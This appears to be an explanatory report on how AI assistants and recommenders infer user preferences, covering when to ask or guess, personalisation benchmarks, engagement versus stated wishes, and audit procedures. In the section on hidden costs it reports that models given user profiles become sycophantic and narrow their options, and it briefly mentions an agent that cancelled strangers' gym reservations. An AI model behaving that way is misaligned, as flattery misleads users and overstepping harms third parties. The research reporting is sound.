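Search engines and video apps infer what people want mostly from what they do. A conversational assistant can also ask users what they want and draw on what they said in earlier conversations. It still has to infer a good deal, because people don't want to answer questions about every request. *Personalisation* means changing a system's output for one user based on what it has recorded or inferred about that user. Developers often do this by adding the user's records to the model's input, without changing the model's weights. Updating the weights based on users' reactions is a separate technique.

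### When to ask and when to guess

Suppose the woman in Leeds tells her assistant to order a replacement cartridge, and it can't tell which of two sizes fits her tap. The right cartridge is worth 10 to her, the wrong one is worth −5, and answering a question costs her 1. If the assistant is 70% sure of the size, its options are worth

guess: 0.70 × 10 − 0.30 × 5 = 5.5

ask: 10 − 1 = 9

so it should ask. At 95% confidence, guessing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25, and it should place the order.

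The general rule is to ask when the expected loss from a wrong guess exceeds the cost of the question:

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the assistant's confidence in its best guess, *L* is the difference in value between a right answer and a wrong one (here 15), and *c* is the value lost by asking. The two options are equally good when *p* is 1 − 1/15, or about 93%.

That threshold rises with the stakes. If a wrong guess were worth −500 instead of −5, guessing at 99% confidence would be worth only 4.9, and the assistant should still ask. The agent that cancelled strangers' gym reservations faced this kind of choice, whereas most of DWIM's spelling corrections were easy to undo.

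The calculation assumes that her answer settles the matter. If she misreads the size one time in ten, asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 − 1 = 7.5, and guessing becomes the better choice above about 83% confidence. The calculation also assumes that the assistant's confidence is accurate. An assistant that claims 95% confidence but is right only 70% of the time will skip the question and lose 3.5 on an average request. A question is worth asking only if some possible answer would change what the assistant does, so it may need to ask how many handles the tap has but not what colour the kitchen is.

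A system with memory can ask fewer questions, since it can use one answer about the tap for years. But an old answer can be wrong too, if she has since replaced the tap.

### Whether models ask

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) describe a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to pay her rent. She assumes it will schedule the payment for the end of the month on her credit card. Instead, the chatbot pays at once from her current account, and she gets overdraft fees that one question would have prevented.

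The researchers tested language models on 500 planning puzzles from five domains, including stacking blocks and operating satellites. Each puzzle had a simulated person with two to six goals, and the researchers hid at least one from the model. They gave the model the other goals, the true state of the world, the person's partly mistaken beliefs about it, and the plan she expected the machine to follow. The plan contained clues to the hidden goals. For example, if it included calibrating a camera for a particular target, she probably wanted a picture of that target.

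None of the four models in the first experiment asked a question, but this is weaker evidence because the prompts told them to name the person's goals in a single reply. Their guesses were often wrong. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 named exactly the right goals in 12% of the satellite puzzles and 52% of the planetary rover puzzles. Google's Gemma 4's rate ranged from 4% to 31% across the five domains. Most runs of the other two models timed out or exceeded the models' text length limits.

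In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to ask questions, and another language model answered as the user. Gemma's score on the block puzzles rose from 13% to 42%, but Qwen's score on the rover puzzles fell from 52% to 37%. After asking questions, both models more often added goals that the person didn't have. When the final question was worded the same way, the share of Qwen's answers with such goals rose from 11% to 36%.

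The simulated user was part of the problem. Sometimes it listed all the hidden goals, leaving the model nothing to infer, and sometimes it mixed false statements into a correct answer. Real people also give muddled answers, but probably not in the same way. The experiment shows that a model can ask a reasonable question and then use the reply poorly, so the value of 9 for asking is an upper limit. All the models were small or mid-sized, and stronger ones may do better.

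### Why counting clicks fails

Instead of asking what someone wants, an assistant can look for the answer in their history. Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PERSONATRAIL* with requests such as "Find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy". They invented 200 users and had a language model browse 317 live websites as each of them, which produced realistic records of pages, clicks and typed words. Each user had a fixed taste on a given site, such as mystery novels, and acted on it in several sessions while looking for different items.

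The obvious method is to find what the user clicks most often. To see how well it works, the researchers tested each method only on naming the preference, separately from the browsing.

| Method | Help given | Correct, one site | Correct, several sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent action | None | 6.9% | 13.2% |
| Most frequent action | The relevant sessions | 41.4% | 39.9% |
| Most frequent action | The relevant sessions and the kind of preference | 86.0% | 77.6% |
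| Language model (Qwen3.6) | None | 61.9% | 67.0% |

Counting fails because the things people click most are search buttons, menus and cookie banners, which often have the highest counts even within the relevant sessions. A user may also have several habits on one site, such as choosing mysteries and choosing films rated above 6, and the counts don't show which habit a request refers to. Counting works well only after someone has decided which records matter and what kind of preference to look for, and those decisions are most of the inference. The language model made them itself and was correct about two thirds of the time.

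Agents did worse when they also had to complete the task on a live website. Yang and colleagues built a memory system that splits a history into episodes, groups similar ones, and writes a short description of each recurring habit. When a request arrives, the system retrieves at most three episodes and four habits. With this help, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 63% of preference tasks involving one site, the best of six models. On tasks spanning two or three sites, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini did best, at 26%. Without any history, no model got above 2%.

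The automated evaluator judged that the agent had received adequate information about the user from the memory system in 62–96% of failed tasks, depending on the model. The agent then failed to apply that information or to navigate the website, so better inference alone would not have fixed these cases.

The invented users resemble real shoppers in some ways. They take a median of 9 actions per session, against 8 in real shopping records, and have a similar tendency to return to pages. But they are much more consistent, and none of them makes a plan and then acts against it. The test also doesn't let an agent ask follow-up questions, so an agent gets no credit for recognising when its guess is poor.

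### Combining months of records

A useful answer may depend on records from different parts of someone's life. A person who asks where to eat tonight might have ordered vegetarian food all month and booked a seven o'clock train. *LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around such requests. It has 150 synthetic users, each with a 12-week history, 300 requests, and 143,008 records of activity related to clothing, food, housing and travel. The researchers, several of whom worked at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, used anonymised logs from a commercial service to keep the synthetic behaviour realistic.

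A language model scored answers from 1 to 5 on how fully and deeply they used the relevant evidence. Of 19 models given the complete log, a Gemini Flash model from Google scored highest, at 3.90. When the researchers gave the models only the relevant records, every model improved, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored highest, at 4.07. Irrelevant records therefore made the answers worse, but the top score was still below 5 without them, so finding the right records is only part of the difficulty. On requests that needed several kinds of record, Kimi's score fell from 4.14 to 3.11 when it saw only one kind.

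Developers often have a model condense a history into short facts to save space. This scored 0.21 points lower on average than searching the original records. Gemini Flash scored 2.90 with condensed facts, 3.13 with search and 3.90 with the full log. Condensing means deciding what to keep before knowing what the person will ask. For example, a note that someone "often eats vegetarian food" leaves out that they do so only on weekdays.

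These scores measure how well an answer fits a rubric that a language model wrote. No users rated the answers. In a check on 40 responses, human annotators' rankings agreed with the automatic judge's about 77% of the time. This supports using the rubric to measure whether an answer uses the evidence, but it doesn't show whether the person would want that evidence used.

People also mention their preferences in passing and then talk about something else for weeks. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) created 100 synthetic users with 1,300 preferences and tested seven models on the users' chat histories. The researchers varied how each preference came up. The woman in Leeds might say outright that she hates phoning tradespeople, or mention it while discussing something else. She might ask sarcastically who doesn't love twenty minutes of hold music. Or she might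 complain after two separate calls, leaving the assistant to infer the preference from both complaints.

Performance fell as the hints became less direct and the histories grew from about 2,000 tokens to 142,000. It fell further when the unrelated chat came after the relevant remark instead of around it, even at the same total length. The declines were clearest in OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Most of the others used preferences so little in open-ended answers that their performance had less room to fall.

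One remedy Guo and colleagues tried was adding a sentence that reminded the model to consider the user's past preferences. For the GPT-5 models, this helped about as much as retrieving the relevant passages at 142,000 tokens, but retrieval worked better at 247,000. A model that improves after a reminder already had the information and could interpret it, but didn't apply it unprompted. The researchers also found that multiple-choice questions overstated the models' ability, since a model could often find the right answer by picking the option that looked different from the others, without knowing anything about the user.

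### Reading intent from a screen

A phone can record more than any single app can, because it can capture the screen as its owner moves between apps. In "Small Models, Big Results" (2025), Cohen, Halpern and colleagues at Google describe how a model small enough to run on the phone can work out from such a record what the owner was trying to do.

Their method has two stages. In the first, a small model takes each screen, along with the ones just before and after it, and writes a short summary of what was on it and what the user did. The model may also speculate about the user's purpose in a separate field, which the system discards. In the second stage, another small model takes the summaries in order and writes a sentence stating the user's overall intent. For the woman in Leeds, the summaries might record that she opened a page about tap cartridges, copied a part number and pasted it into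 a shop's search box. The second model could then write that she was trying to buy that part.

Discarding the field keeps an early wrong guess from affecting everything that follows. When training the second model, the researchers also removed from the correct answers any detail that the summaries lacked, since otherwise the model would learn to invent such details. With this method, an 8-billion-parameter Gemini model performed about as well as a much larger one. Running a small model on the phone also means that the screens don't have to be sent elsewhere.

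People don't fully agree on what a recorded session was for. Earlier work at Google found agreement of about 80% for website sessions and 76% for phone sessions. Someone who compares two faucets and buys the cheaper one may have wanted to save money or preferred its look, and the screens would be the same either way. This disagreement limits how high a model can score in practice when its answer is compared with a person's.

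### Personal Intelligence

Google began offering personalisation of this breadth in January 2026, with a feature of its Gemini assistant called Personal Intelligence. Users who switch it on can let Gemini draw on their Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and search history. Google first offered it to paying subscribers in the United States and soon added it to AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine.

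In the announcement, a Google executive described queuing at a tyre shop without knowing his car's tyre size. Gemini found the size and suggested all-weather tyres, citing family road trips it found in his photos. He also needed his number plate, and Gemini read it from a picture. Much of this is retrieving facts with one right answer, such as the number plate, but the suggestion of all-weather tyres depends on a guess about how the family will use the car.

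Google gave its own example of how such guesses go wrong. Hundreds of photos taken at a golf course might lead Gemini to conclude that a man loves golf, when in fact he loves his son and goes along to watch him play. More photos would only make the mistaken conclusion look stronger. Google's answer was that the user can correct Gemini by saying that he doesn't like golf, but he can only do this if he notices the mistake. A suggested golfing holiday would reveal it, but he may never find out about a better suggestion that Gemini left out in favour of golf.

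Press reports also describe an internal plan at Google to turn Search into a personal agent, though the company may not release what it planned. If Search did begin to book and buy things, a wrong guess would do more harm, so by the ask-or-guess rule it should ask more often than a search engine that only shows links.

### What personalisation does to the answers

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured three side effects of personalisation in 13 models. The first was irrelevant personalisation, as when an assistant brings up the woman's poor sleep while explaining how to fit a cartridge. The second was narrowing, in which the assistant leaves out options that would be useful to her. The third was *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

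Each model answered under four conditions: with no personal context, with relevant excerpts from past conversations, with a profile of the user, and with both the excerpts and the profile. The profile covered ten attributes, including age, job, health, mood and preferences. The table gives averages over the 13 models, calculated from the paper's individual scores. Higher is better in every row.

| | No context | Past conversations | Profile | Both |
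|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details | 100 | 95 | 51 | 54 |
| Including options useful to this user | 81 | 55 | 43 | 40 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 87 | 67 | 31 | 25 |

The profile caused most of the drop in scores. With both sources, the three scores fell by 45.9, 41.7 and 61.7 points. Models differed greatly on the first measure, where GPT-5.4-mini still scored 96.5 with both sources and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6.

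To check that the content of the profile was responsible, Wang and colleagues reversed the preference stated in it. The model's answer switched sides in 94.8% of cases. This is good evidence that the models were following the stated preference, since a general tendency to be agreeable when a profile is present wouldn't produce opposite answers.

They also tried having each model first assess whether it needed the personal information. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 21.5 to 81.0, but the score for useful options rose only from 22.1 to 36.3, and the score for resisting sycophancy only from 0.4 to 21.0. It is easier to stop an assistant from mentioning someone's insomnia than to stop the profile from shaping which options it offers. A user who sees no mention of herself in the answer also has less reason to suspect that her profile influenced it.

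The researchers wrote questions to tempt a model to personalise and supplied synthetic conversations for it to draw on, so these figures don't estimate how often the problems occur in ordinary use. They also counted as risks some behaviours that people may welcome, such as a gentler tone for someone who is upset. Their human raters didn't consistently find the more altered answers less useful. The narrowing result is harder to dismiss, because the measure counts only options judged useful to that particular user, and dropping unsuitable ones wouldn't have lowered the score.

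### What it does to the people

A change in a model's answers may not change its users to the same degree. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a description of the person based on a long questionnaire, and the control group's received no personal information.

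Participants in every group felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and rated it as more competent and useful. Personalisation made almost no difference. Average closeness was 4.22 with the questionnaire, 4.18 with memory and 4.16 with neither. People did notice the personalisation, so its being too subtle doesn't explain the lack of an effect. The researchers attribute the changes over time to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but every participant used a chatbot, so we can't tell from the trial what answering the same surveys for five days would have done alone.

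After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than the control group. The memory group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on that day and differed from the control only in its instructions about how to personalise, so the instructions may have put people off. Akbulut and colleagues also counted personal disclosures in the transcripts and found that they increased faster with the memory-based chatbot, although those participants didn't report sharing more. That analysis was exploratory and the effect was small. If the effect holds up, people gradually tell an assistant with a memory more about themselves without being aware of it.

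The trial is consistent with the large effects Wang and colleagues found, because they examined whether answers became narrower or more flattering, while the trial measured how people felt and behaved over a week of conversations on one subject. A person could get a worse list of options every day and still like the assistant just as much.

### Which inferences people accept

Users rarely see what a system has concluded about them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that shows them these conclusions. It takes a user's exported ChatGPT history, extracts facts from the messages, and has a language model draw further conclusions, each with a confidence level and links to the messages behind it. For example, someone who asked for help with a sick-leave email might see that the model concluded she feels pressure to work while ill. Because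 she never said so, the researchers distinguish this inference from a memory of what she did say.

Eighteen regular ChatGPT users examined 215 inferences about themselves. They were more curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of the uncomfortable ones were wrong or distorted. Others were accurate, but the person wanted them hidden or saw no reason for the system to have them. Depending on the problem, people wanted to correct an inference, delete it, or keep it but restrict who could use it.

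Even participants with strong privacy concerns were generally comfortable with the company behind the chatbot using inferences about them to improve its replies. They were much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps having those inferences. This matters because, as Monteiro and colleagues note, OpenAI has introduced advertisements based on the content of conversations. The eighteen participants were willing to hand over their chat histories, so they are probably more relaxed about privacy than most people, and their curiosity may not generalise. Their discomfort with advertisers is harder to explain by how they were selected, since more private people would presumably object at least as strongly.

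An assistant could be more open about its inferences without showing people a long list of them. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the automatic judge also marked answers down for needlessly reciting exact times and places or drawing conclusions about someone's personality. Models that personalised more tended to do worse on this, but six of the 19 scored reasonably well on both. For the dinner request, an assistant could suggest a vegetarian place near the station and add that it had assumed she was catching the seven o'clock train, without reciting everything she had eaten that month. She could correct the assumption in a few words.

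## Testing inferred preferences against stated ones

An assistant can state its assumptions so that people can correct them. But a video app shows its guess about what the woman in Leeds wants only as a row of thumbnails, so its developers have to ask her whether the guess is right.

What a person says she wants may be as misleading as what she clicks on. But people make different mistakes when they answer questions than when they scroll through clips late at night, so comparing their answers with their clicks can expose errors that neither would show alone.

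*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a model in which continued use and long sessions don't reliably show that users are satisfied. In this model, even a company that cares only about its users' welfare still has reason to ask them what they want.

### Why long sessions don't show satisfaction

In the model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time. Part of her reacts impulsively to each item, and the rest of her knows what the visit is worth. If an item appeals to her impulsive side, she moves on to the next without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, she decides deliberately whether to continue.

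After each item, let *p* be the chance that a user continues on impulse, and *q* the chance that she is still interested. While she is interested, each item is worth *v* to her on average. *W* is the value she would have got from spending the same time elsewhere.

She sees the first item for certain, is still interested in a second with probability *q*, in a third with probability *q*², and so on. The expected number of items that interest her is therefore 1 + *q* + *q*² + …, which equals 1 / (1 − *q*), and each leaves her better off by *v* − *W*. Once her interest runs out, she would like to leave, but she can't until an item fails to catch her impulse. That adds *p* + *p*² + …, or *p* / (1 − *p*), further items on average. They give her nothing, and each costs her *W*. Adding the two stretches together gives

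net benefit = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*)

session length = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

If the net benefit would be negative, she doesn't visit, and both figures are zero. The table shows the results for *W* = 1 and *v* = 3.

| Feed | *p* | *q* | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull on impulse | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| Strong pull | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
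| Slightly stronger pull | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 (she quits) |
| No pull, longer-lasting interest | 0 | about 0.93 | 14 | 28 |

The second and fourth feeds both produce sessions of 14 items, but the fourth is worth 28 times as much to her. A company that records only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps increasing the pull on impulse, sessions will lengthen to 15 items at *p* = 10/11, where a visit is worth nothing to her. Any further increase makes her stop coming, just when the company, judging by session length, would think she liked the app most.

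The problem can also arise without impulse. Take a feed with *p* = 0, *q* = 0.9 and *v* = 1.5. Its sessions last 10 items, twice as long as the first feed's, but are worth 5, half as much. A ten-part series on replacing a tap cartridge might have this effect if one short video would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the feed with the longest sessions is worse for the user than the best available feed, it either appeals more to impulse or holds her interest longer with less valuable items.

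Minimizing the pull on impulse isn't always right either, since gripping material may also be better. If *v* rises with *p*, as in *v* = 3 + *p*, the net benefit climbs from 10 at *p* = 0 to about 11.5 at *p* = 0.55, then falls to zero at about *p* = 0.94.

The model assumes that her deliberate side is right about what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no one can avoid normative assumptions of this kind. The model also assumes that she correctly predicts what a visit will be worth. If she underestimates how long she'll stay, she may keep coming back to a feed that leaves her worse off.

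### Data that can tell the feeds apart

The simplest addition is a short survey after some sessions on whether the time was well spent. Kleinberg and colleagues work out how the answers should vary with session length. On the feed with *p* = 0.9, sessions of 9 items are worth 3.7 on average, sessions of 20 are worth 0.7, and sessions of 30 are worth −5.7, because most of a very long session comes after she has lost interest. On the feed with longer-lasting interest, every extra item adds 2. So if ratings rise with session length at first and then fall, the content is probably valuable but hard to put down.

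Developers can also ask people how much they meant to view. If a user planned to view 5 items and viewed 14, impulse accounts for the other 9. If *p* is the probability that impulse leads her to view another item each time, the expected number of extra items is *p* / (1 − *p*), and setting this equal to 9 gives *p* = 0.9. The gap between planned and actual use is a good way to diagnose unwanted use, but minimizing it would be a poor target, because an app that nobody opens has no unwanted use.

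A third source is the number of people who visit. *W* varies because some people have better things to do than others. With *p* = 0.9, a visit is worth 15 − 14*W*, so only people whose *W* is below about 1.07 will visit. Anyone whose *W* is below 3 will visit either of the feeds without the pull. If a redesign lengthens sessions while fewer people open the app, impulse is a likely explanation.

Interface changes can also help show which content appeals to impulse. If an app introduces autoplay and people watch far more celebrity gossip but only slightly more science, the gossip probably appeals more to impulse. This inference relies on an assumption about what autoplay does, and Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that such an assumption can't come from the data alone. Autoplay also saves effort for someone who is still interested, such as a cook with dough on her hands.

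### Whether people want the posts they engage with

The model shows that higher engagement doesn't always mean higher welfare, but whether this is true of a real service has to be measured. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured it on Twitter, whose personalised feed ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, such as by replying, retweeting or lingering. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their personalised feed while hiding the page from them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed.

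Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. For each one, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel. Because every participant rated both feeds, differences between people can't explain the results. Milli and colleagues reported effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings normally vary from tweet to tweet.

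| Personalised feed compared with the most recent tweets | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility towards the opposing political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the personalised feed. Time spent therefore conflicted with stated preferences mainly for political tweets, and even there the difference was fairly small. For tweets overall, the two only just agreed, so the study doesn't support the claim that ranking by engagement gives people a feed they dislike.

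*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that Twitter amplified emotional and toxic tweets. It compared people's feeds with the accounts they had chosen to follow. Following an account shows what someone wants less precisely than an answer about a particular tweet, since someone may follow a friend without wanting to read all her arguments.

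Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preferences. They scored the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, giving 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the personalised feed, and fewer of them attacked a political opponent.

But the new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became less hostile without increasing people's exposure to their own side. Nobody used either feed, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half the tweets in the pool. People might welcome civil posts from opponents if the pool had more of them.

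Stated preferences don't always favour a person's own group. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research by Agan and colleagues on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences showed people less from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. The results may differ because people favour their own race or religion mostly without thinking, but favour their own party partly on purpose. If so, asking people to reflect would reduce racial or religious bias more than partisan bias.

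In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them, giving more to the kinds they would want in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources but didn't engage with those sources any more than with unreliable ones.

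This study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers wanted to interview people who had one and excluded those who didn't. Only 4 of the 38 people who passed the other checks showed no gap, but the criterion for a gap was easy to meet. It counted anyone who engaged with a low-quality post and then, in the second task, gave that kind of post one coin or none. With ten coins for eight posts, an even split is 1.25 coins each, so giving one coin is hardly a rejection. The two tasks also differed in time pressure, which may have caused part of the gap. But people also hurry through real feeds, so this explains the result more than it undermines it.

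In interviews, the final 20 participants built a feed for a fictional person from 15 posts. Their choices resembled an engagement-ranked feed less than random selections did. Unlike the simulated Twitter feed, theirs contained a fair mix of political views. But the researchers had deliberately included a mix of views in the 15 posts, and the participants were choosing for someone else. People may well choose a more balanced feed for a stranger than they would want themselves.

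### How much use people would rather do without

Someone who says she spends too long on social media may only be saying what people expect to hear. The randomised experiment in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) let people act on that complaint by setting limits on their own future screen time. It also offered temporary incentives to cut down. The study ran in 2020 with roughly 2,000 American adults and covered six major platforms, according to a 2026 policy brief by Allcott and colleagues.

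People who could set limits used social media substantially less. Someone who is happy with the time she spends has no reason to set a limit that restricts her, so choosing such a limit is better evidence of unwanted use than a survey answer. Use also stayed lower after the incentives ended, which suggests that social media is habit-forming. This makes it harder to infer what people want from usage logs, because a person's use this month partly reflects habits the app helped create last month.

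The experiment also suggested that people are partly unaware of their own self-control problems, which weakens one of the tests that Kleinberg and colleagues propose. If people expect to spend ten minutes on an app but spend an hour, they'll keep opening it even when it isn't worth an hour to them, so steady visitor numbers will be poor evidence that the app serves them well.

In the brief, Allcott and colleagues attribute about a third of social media use to digital addiction. They estimated this by fitting an economic model to the results. Like the model of the two-sided scroller, it treats the plan people make in advance as a better guide to what they want than what they do later. Participants' reports give some independent support for this choice. They said they were less likely to lose sleep or use their phones to procrastinate, according to Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is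 real*. But they knew they were in a study about cutting down, so their reports may be too positive. And if the estimate is right, about two thirds of use has some other explanation.

### Stated interests and actual reading

News apps often ask new users to choose the subjects they care about, so researchers can compare stated preferences with behaviour without running a survey. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, made this comparison using logs from one mobile news app for January to June 2026. Among 698 users with both a profile and recorded clicks, 77% had listed their most-clicked category as an interest.

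Much of the 77% agreement would happen by chance. When Park randomly paired people's clicks with other users' interests, about 62% matched. One category drew 69% of all clicks in the app, so anyone who had listed it was likely to match. Random lists of the same sizes, drawn according to how often people chose each category, matched 55% of the time. Stated interests therefore contain some information about what someone will read, but a good deal less than the 77% suggests.

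Park also measured the Jaccard overlap between each person's stated categories and the three that person clicked most. This is the number of categories on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 0.23, compared with 0.16 for the randomly paired lists. This measure is biased the other way and understates agreement. A user who lists eight interests and reads only three of them scores only 3/8, or about 0.38, even though everything she reads is on her list.

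Some of the disagreement also arises because some users made few clicks. The third of users whose clicks differed most from their stated preferences had a median of two clicks, compared with eight for the third whose clicks differed least. Among users with at least ten clicks, the average overlap was higher, at 0.31.

People's clicks also matched their stated profiles better when they opened a category page themselves, but about 65% of clicks came through sections that promoted headlines. If a user ignores politics until the app puts an election result at the top of the screen, her click is weak evidence that she should have listed politics as an interest. The app's recommendations can't explain most of the reading either. On days with a recorded recommendation list, only 11% of clicks were on articles in that day's list, slightly above the 9% that Park expected by chance.

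The app kept only the latest version of each profile, without dates. Some users may have updated their interests to match what they had been reading. If so, their stated interests can't serve as an independent check on their behaviour. Nobody asked the 23% whose favourite category was missing from their profile whether they wanted more of it. They may have forgotten to list it, clicked because of where it appeared, or kept up a reading habit they would have liked to drop.

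### Why statements mislead

Users may leave a topic's box unticked and still want news about it. Of the 698 users, 19 had listed no interests at all but presumably wanted some news. People also can't list an interest in something that hasn't happened yet. The app's profiles captured people's main interests but missed much of what they read from day to day. Park treats this as a limit of profiles in general rather than a failure of the app's profiles in particular.

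People also describe themselves as they would like to be, or as they think the questioner would like them to be. This is one reason economists have traditionally trusted choices more than answers. Sexual queries were far rarer in Broder's survey of AltaVista users than in the search log, so a company that believed the survey would have misjudged what its users were looking for. Partly to reduce the pressure to give flattering answers, Kim and colleagues asked participants to design a feed for a fictional person. But that changed the question from what participants wanted to what a person like that ought to see.

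People can also misjudge their preferences when they reflect on them. The woman in Leeds might say at breakfast that the programme about botched kitchens was a waste of an evening, because she is tired and has a meeting at nine. But if it was the only hour all week that made her laugh, her viewing may have been better evidence of what she wants than her answer.

Surveys can also draw too few answers to detect a small change. Suppose half of an app's users call last night's viewing time well spent, and a redesign lowers that share by two percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual level of statistical significance, the company needs about 10,000 answers for each version of the app. If one person in fifty responds, it has to ask half a million people per version, whereas it can record session length for every visitor automatically.

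Asking each person more questions has limited benefit. People get tired, and Milli and colleagues couldn't rule out that fatigue affected the ratings when participants judged about twenty tweets each, although they excluded anyone who failed an attention check. Answers about individual posts also provide little evidence about how people would judge other kinds of posts.

Many platforms deal with the shortage of answers by training a model to predict them and using the predictions in their rankings. This may well improve the rankings, but a predicted answer is itself an inferred preference, so companies can't use it to test their other inferences. That requires real answers, preferably ones that weren't used to train any model.

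### A procedure for the check

These studies suggest a way for a company to test what it has inferred about a person. Before asking her anything, it should record the system's guesses, such as which subjects she wants or how satisfied she was with a session. The questions shouldn't reveal those guesses, because people tend to agree with a suggestion like "You enjoy renovation programmes, don't you?"

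The company should survey a random sample of everyone with an account, including people who have cut down or stopped. In the model, the woman who quits at *p* = 0.92 has no later sessions, so a company that surveys only current visitors will miss the people it has served worst. People who respond to surveys also differ from those who don't. The company can compare the two groups' logs and give more weight to respondents who resemble nonrespondents, although this won't correct for differences that don't appear in the logs.

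Timing matters because satisfaction can change overnight. Researchers should ask one group before a session how long they plan to stay, a second group right afterwards whether the session was worth it, and a third group that same question the next day. The groups should be separate because someone who has just said "twenty minutes" may watch the time more closely.

Questions about particular items and sessions are better than questions about general tastes, which people more easily answer wishfully. The items should include some that the system would not have chosen, mixed in at random as in the Twitter study. Otherwise the company can find out that it showed someone things she didn't want, but not that it left out things she did want. When items compete for a person's time, asking her to divide ten coins among them is more informative than asking yes-or-no questions, because she can say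 yes to everything.

The company should then pair each person's answers with another user's logs to estimate how much agreement it would get by chance. The remaining disagreement may have several causes, and its pattern helps narrow them down.

| Pattern | Likely fault | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings fall in the longest sessions, and people stay longer than they planned | The system treats impulse as preference | Turn off autoplay for a random group and see whether sessions shorten while ratings hold or rise |
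| Sessions lengthen as people planned, but each item gets lower ratings | The system favours padded material | Compare ratings for long and short items that do the same job |
| People say they want a subject but never click on it | They haven't seen it, or the statement is wishful | Show it near the top to a random group |
| People click on a subject they never listed | The profile is incomplete, or the position earned the clicks | Ask whether they want more of it, and move it down for a random group |
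| Guesses match people's old answers but not their new ones | The system relies on outdated records | Repeat the comparison with recent records only |
| A guess conflicts with both the person's clicks and her answers | The system has misread its own data | Trace the guess back to the records behind it |

More than one fault can occur at once, and the confirming experiments matter more than the first diagnosis. The woman in Leeds once ticked a box asking for practical repair videos but, according to the log, has never opened one. If the app puts them at the top of her screen every evening for two weeks and she still ignores them, lack of exposure no longer explains why she doesn't watch them. She may have ticked the box because she likes to think of herself as handy, or she may want to learn some plumbing but be too tired by nine at night. Showing her the same videos on a Saturday morning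 would help to tell which.

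## Deciding what to do when behaviour and stated wishes conflict

Suppose the checks confirm that the woman in Leeds meant it when she said on Sunday that she wanted to be asleep by eleven on work nights, and that she also keeps watching clips past midnight. More measurement won't remove the conflict. At eleven on Tuesday the app will either keep showing her clips or stop, so its developers need a rule for choosing between the two.

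### Five rules for Tuesday night

They could follow her behaviour. The app queues another clip, she watches until one, and Sunday's remark has no effect at all.

If the app follows her statement instead, it stops at eleven. That helps on an ordinary night, but not when she is waiting up for her daughter. Her statement also doesn't help the app choose what to show at nine o'clock, because it can't learn which programmes she likes from a wish about bedtime.

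A third rule gives some weight to both her behaviour and her stated wishes. A fourth is to ask her again at a calmer moment, such as lunch on Wednesday, when she can consider both the clips and the tiredness. Her answer will come too late for Tuesday, but it can improve Thursday night.

Finally, she could set a binding rule on Sunday that the app must refuse clips after eleven on work nights, even if she asks for them. This is the only option that applies her calm judgement when she is least likely to exercise it. But it also lets her decision on Sunday override what she wants on Tuesday, when she may have a good reason to object.

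### Weighting requests against behaviour

Recommenders usually score each item by adding up predictions, such as the chance that someone will click, like or comment, each multiplied by a weight. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add one more term for a request in plain language:

score(item) = Σ *w*ₖ × *f*ₖ(item) + *w*_control × *v*(item, request)

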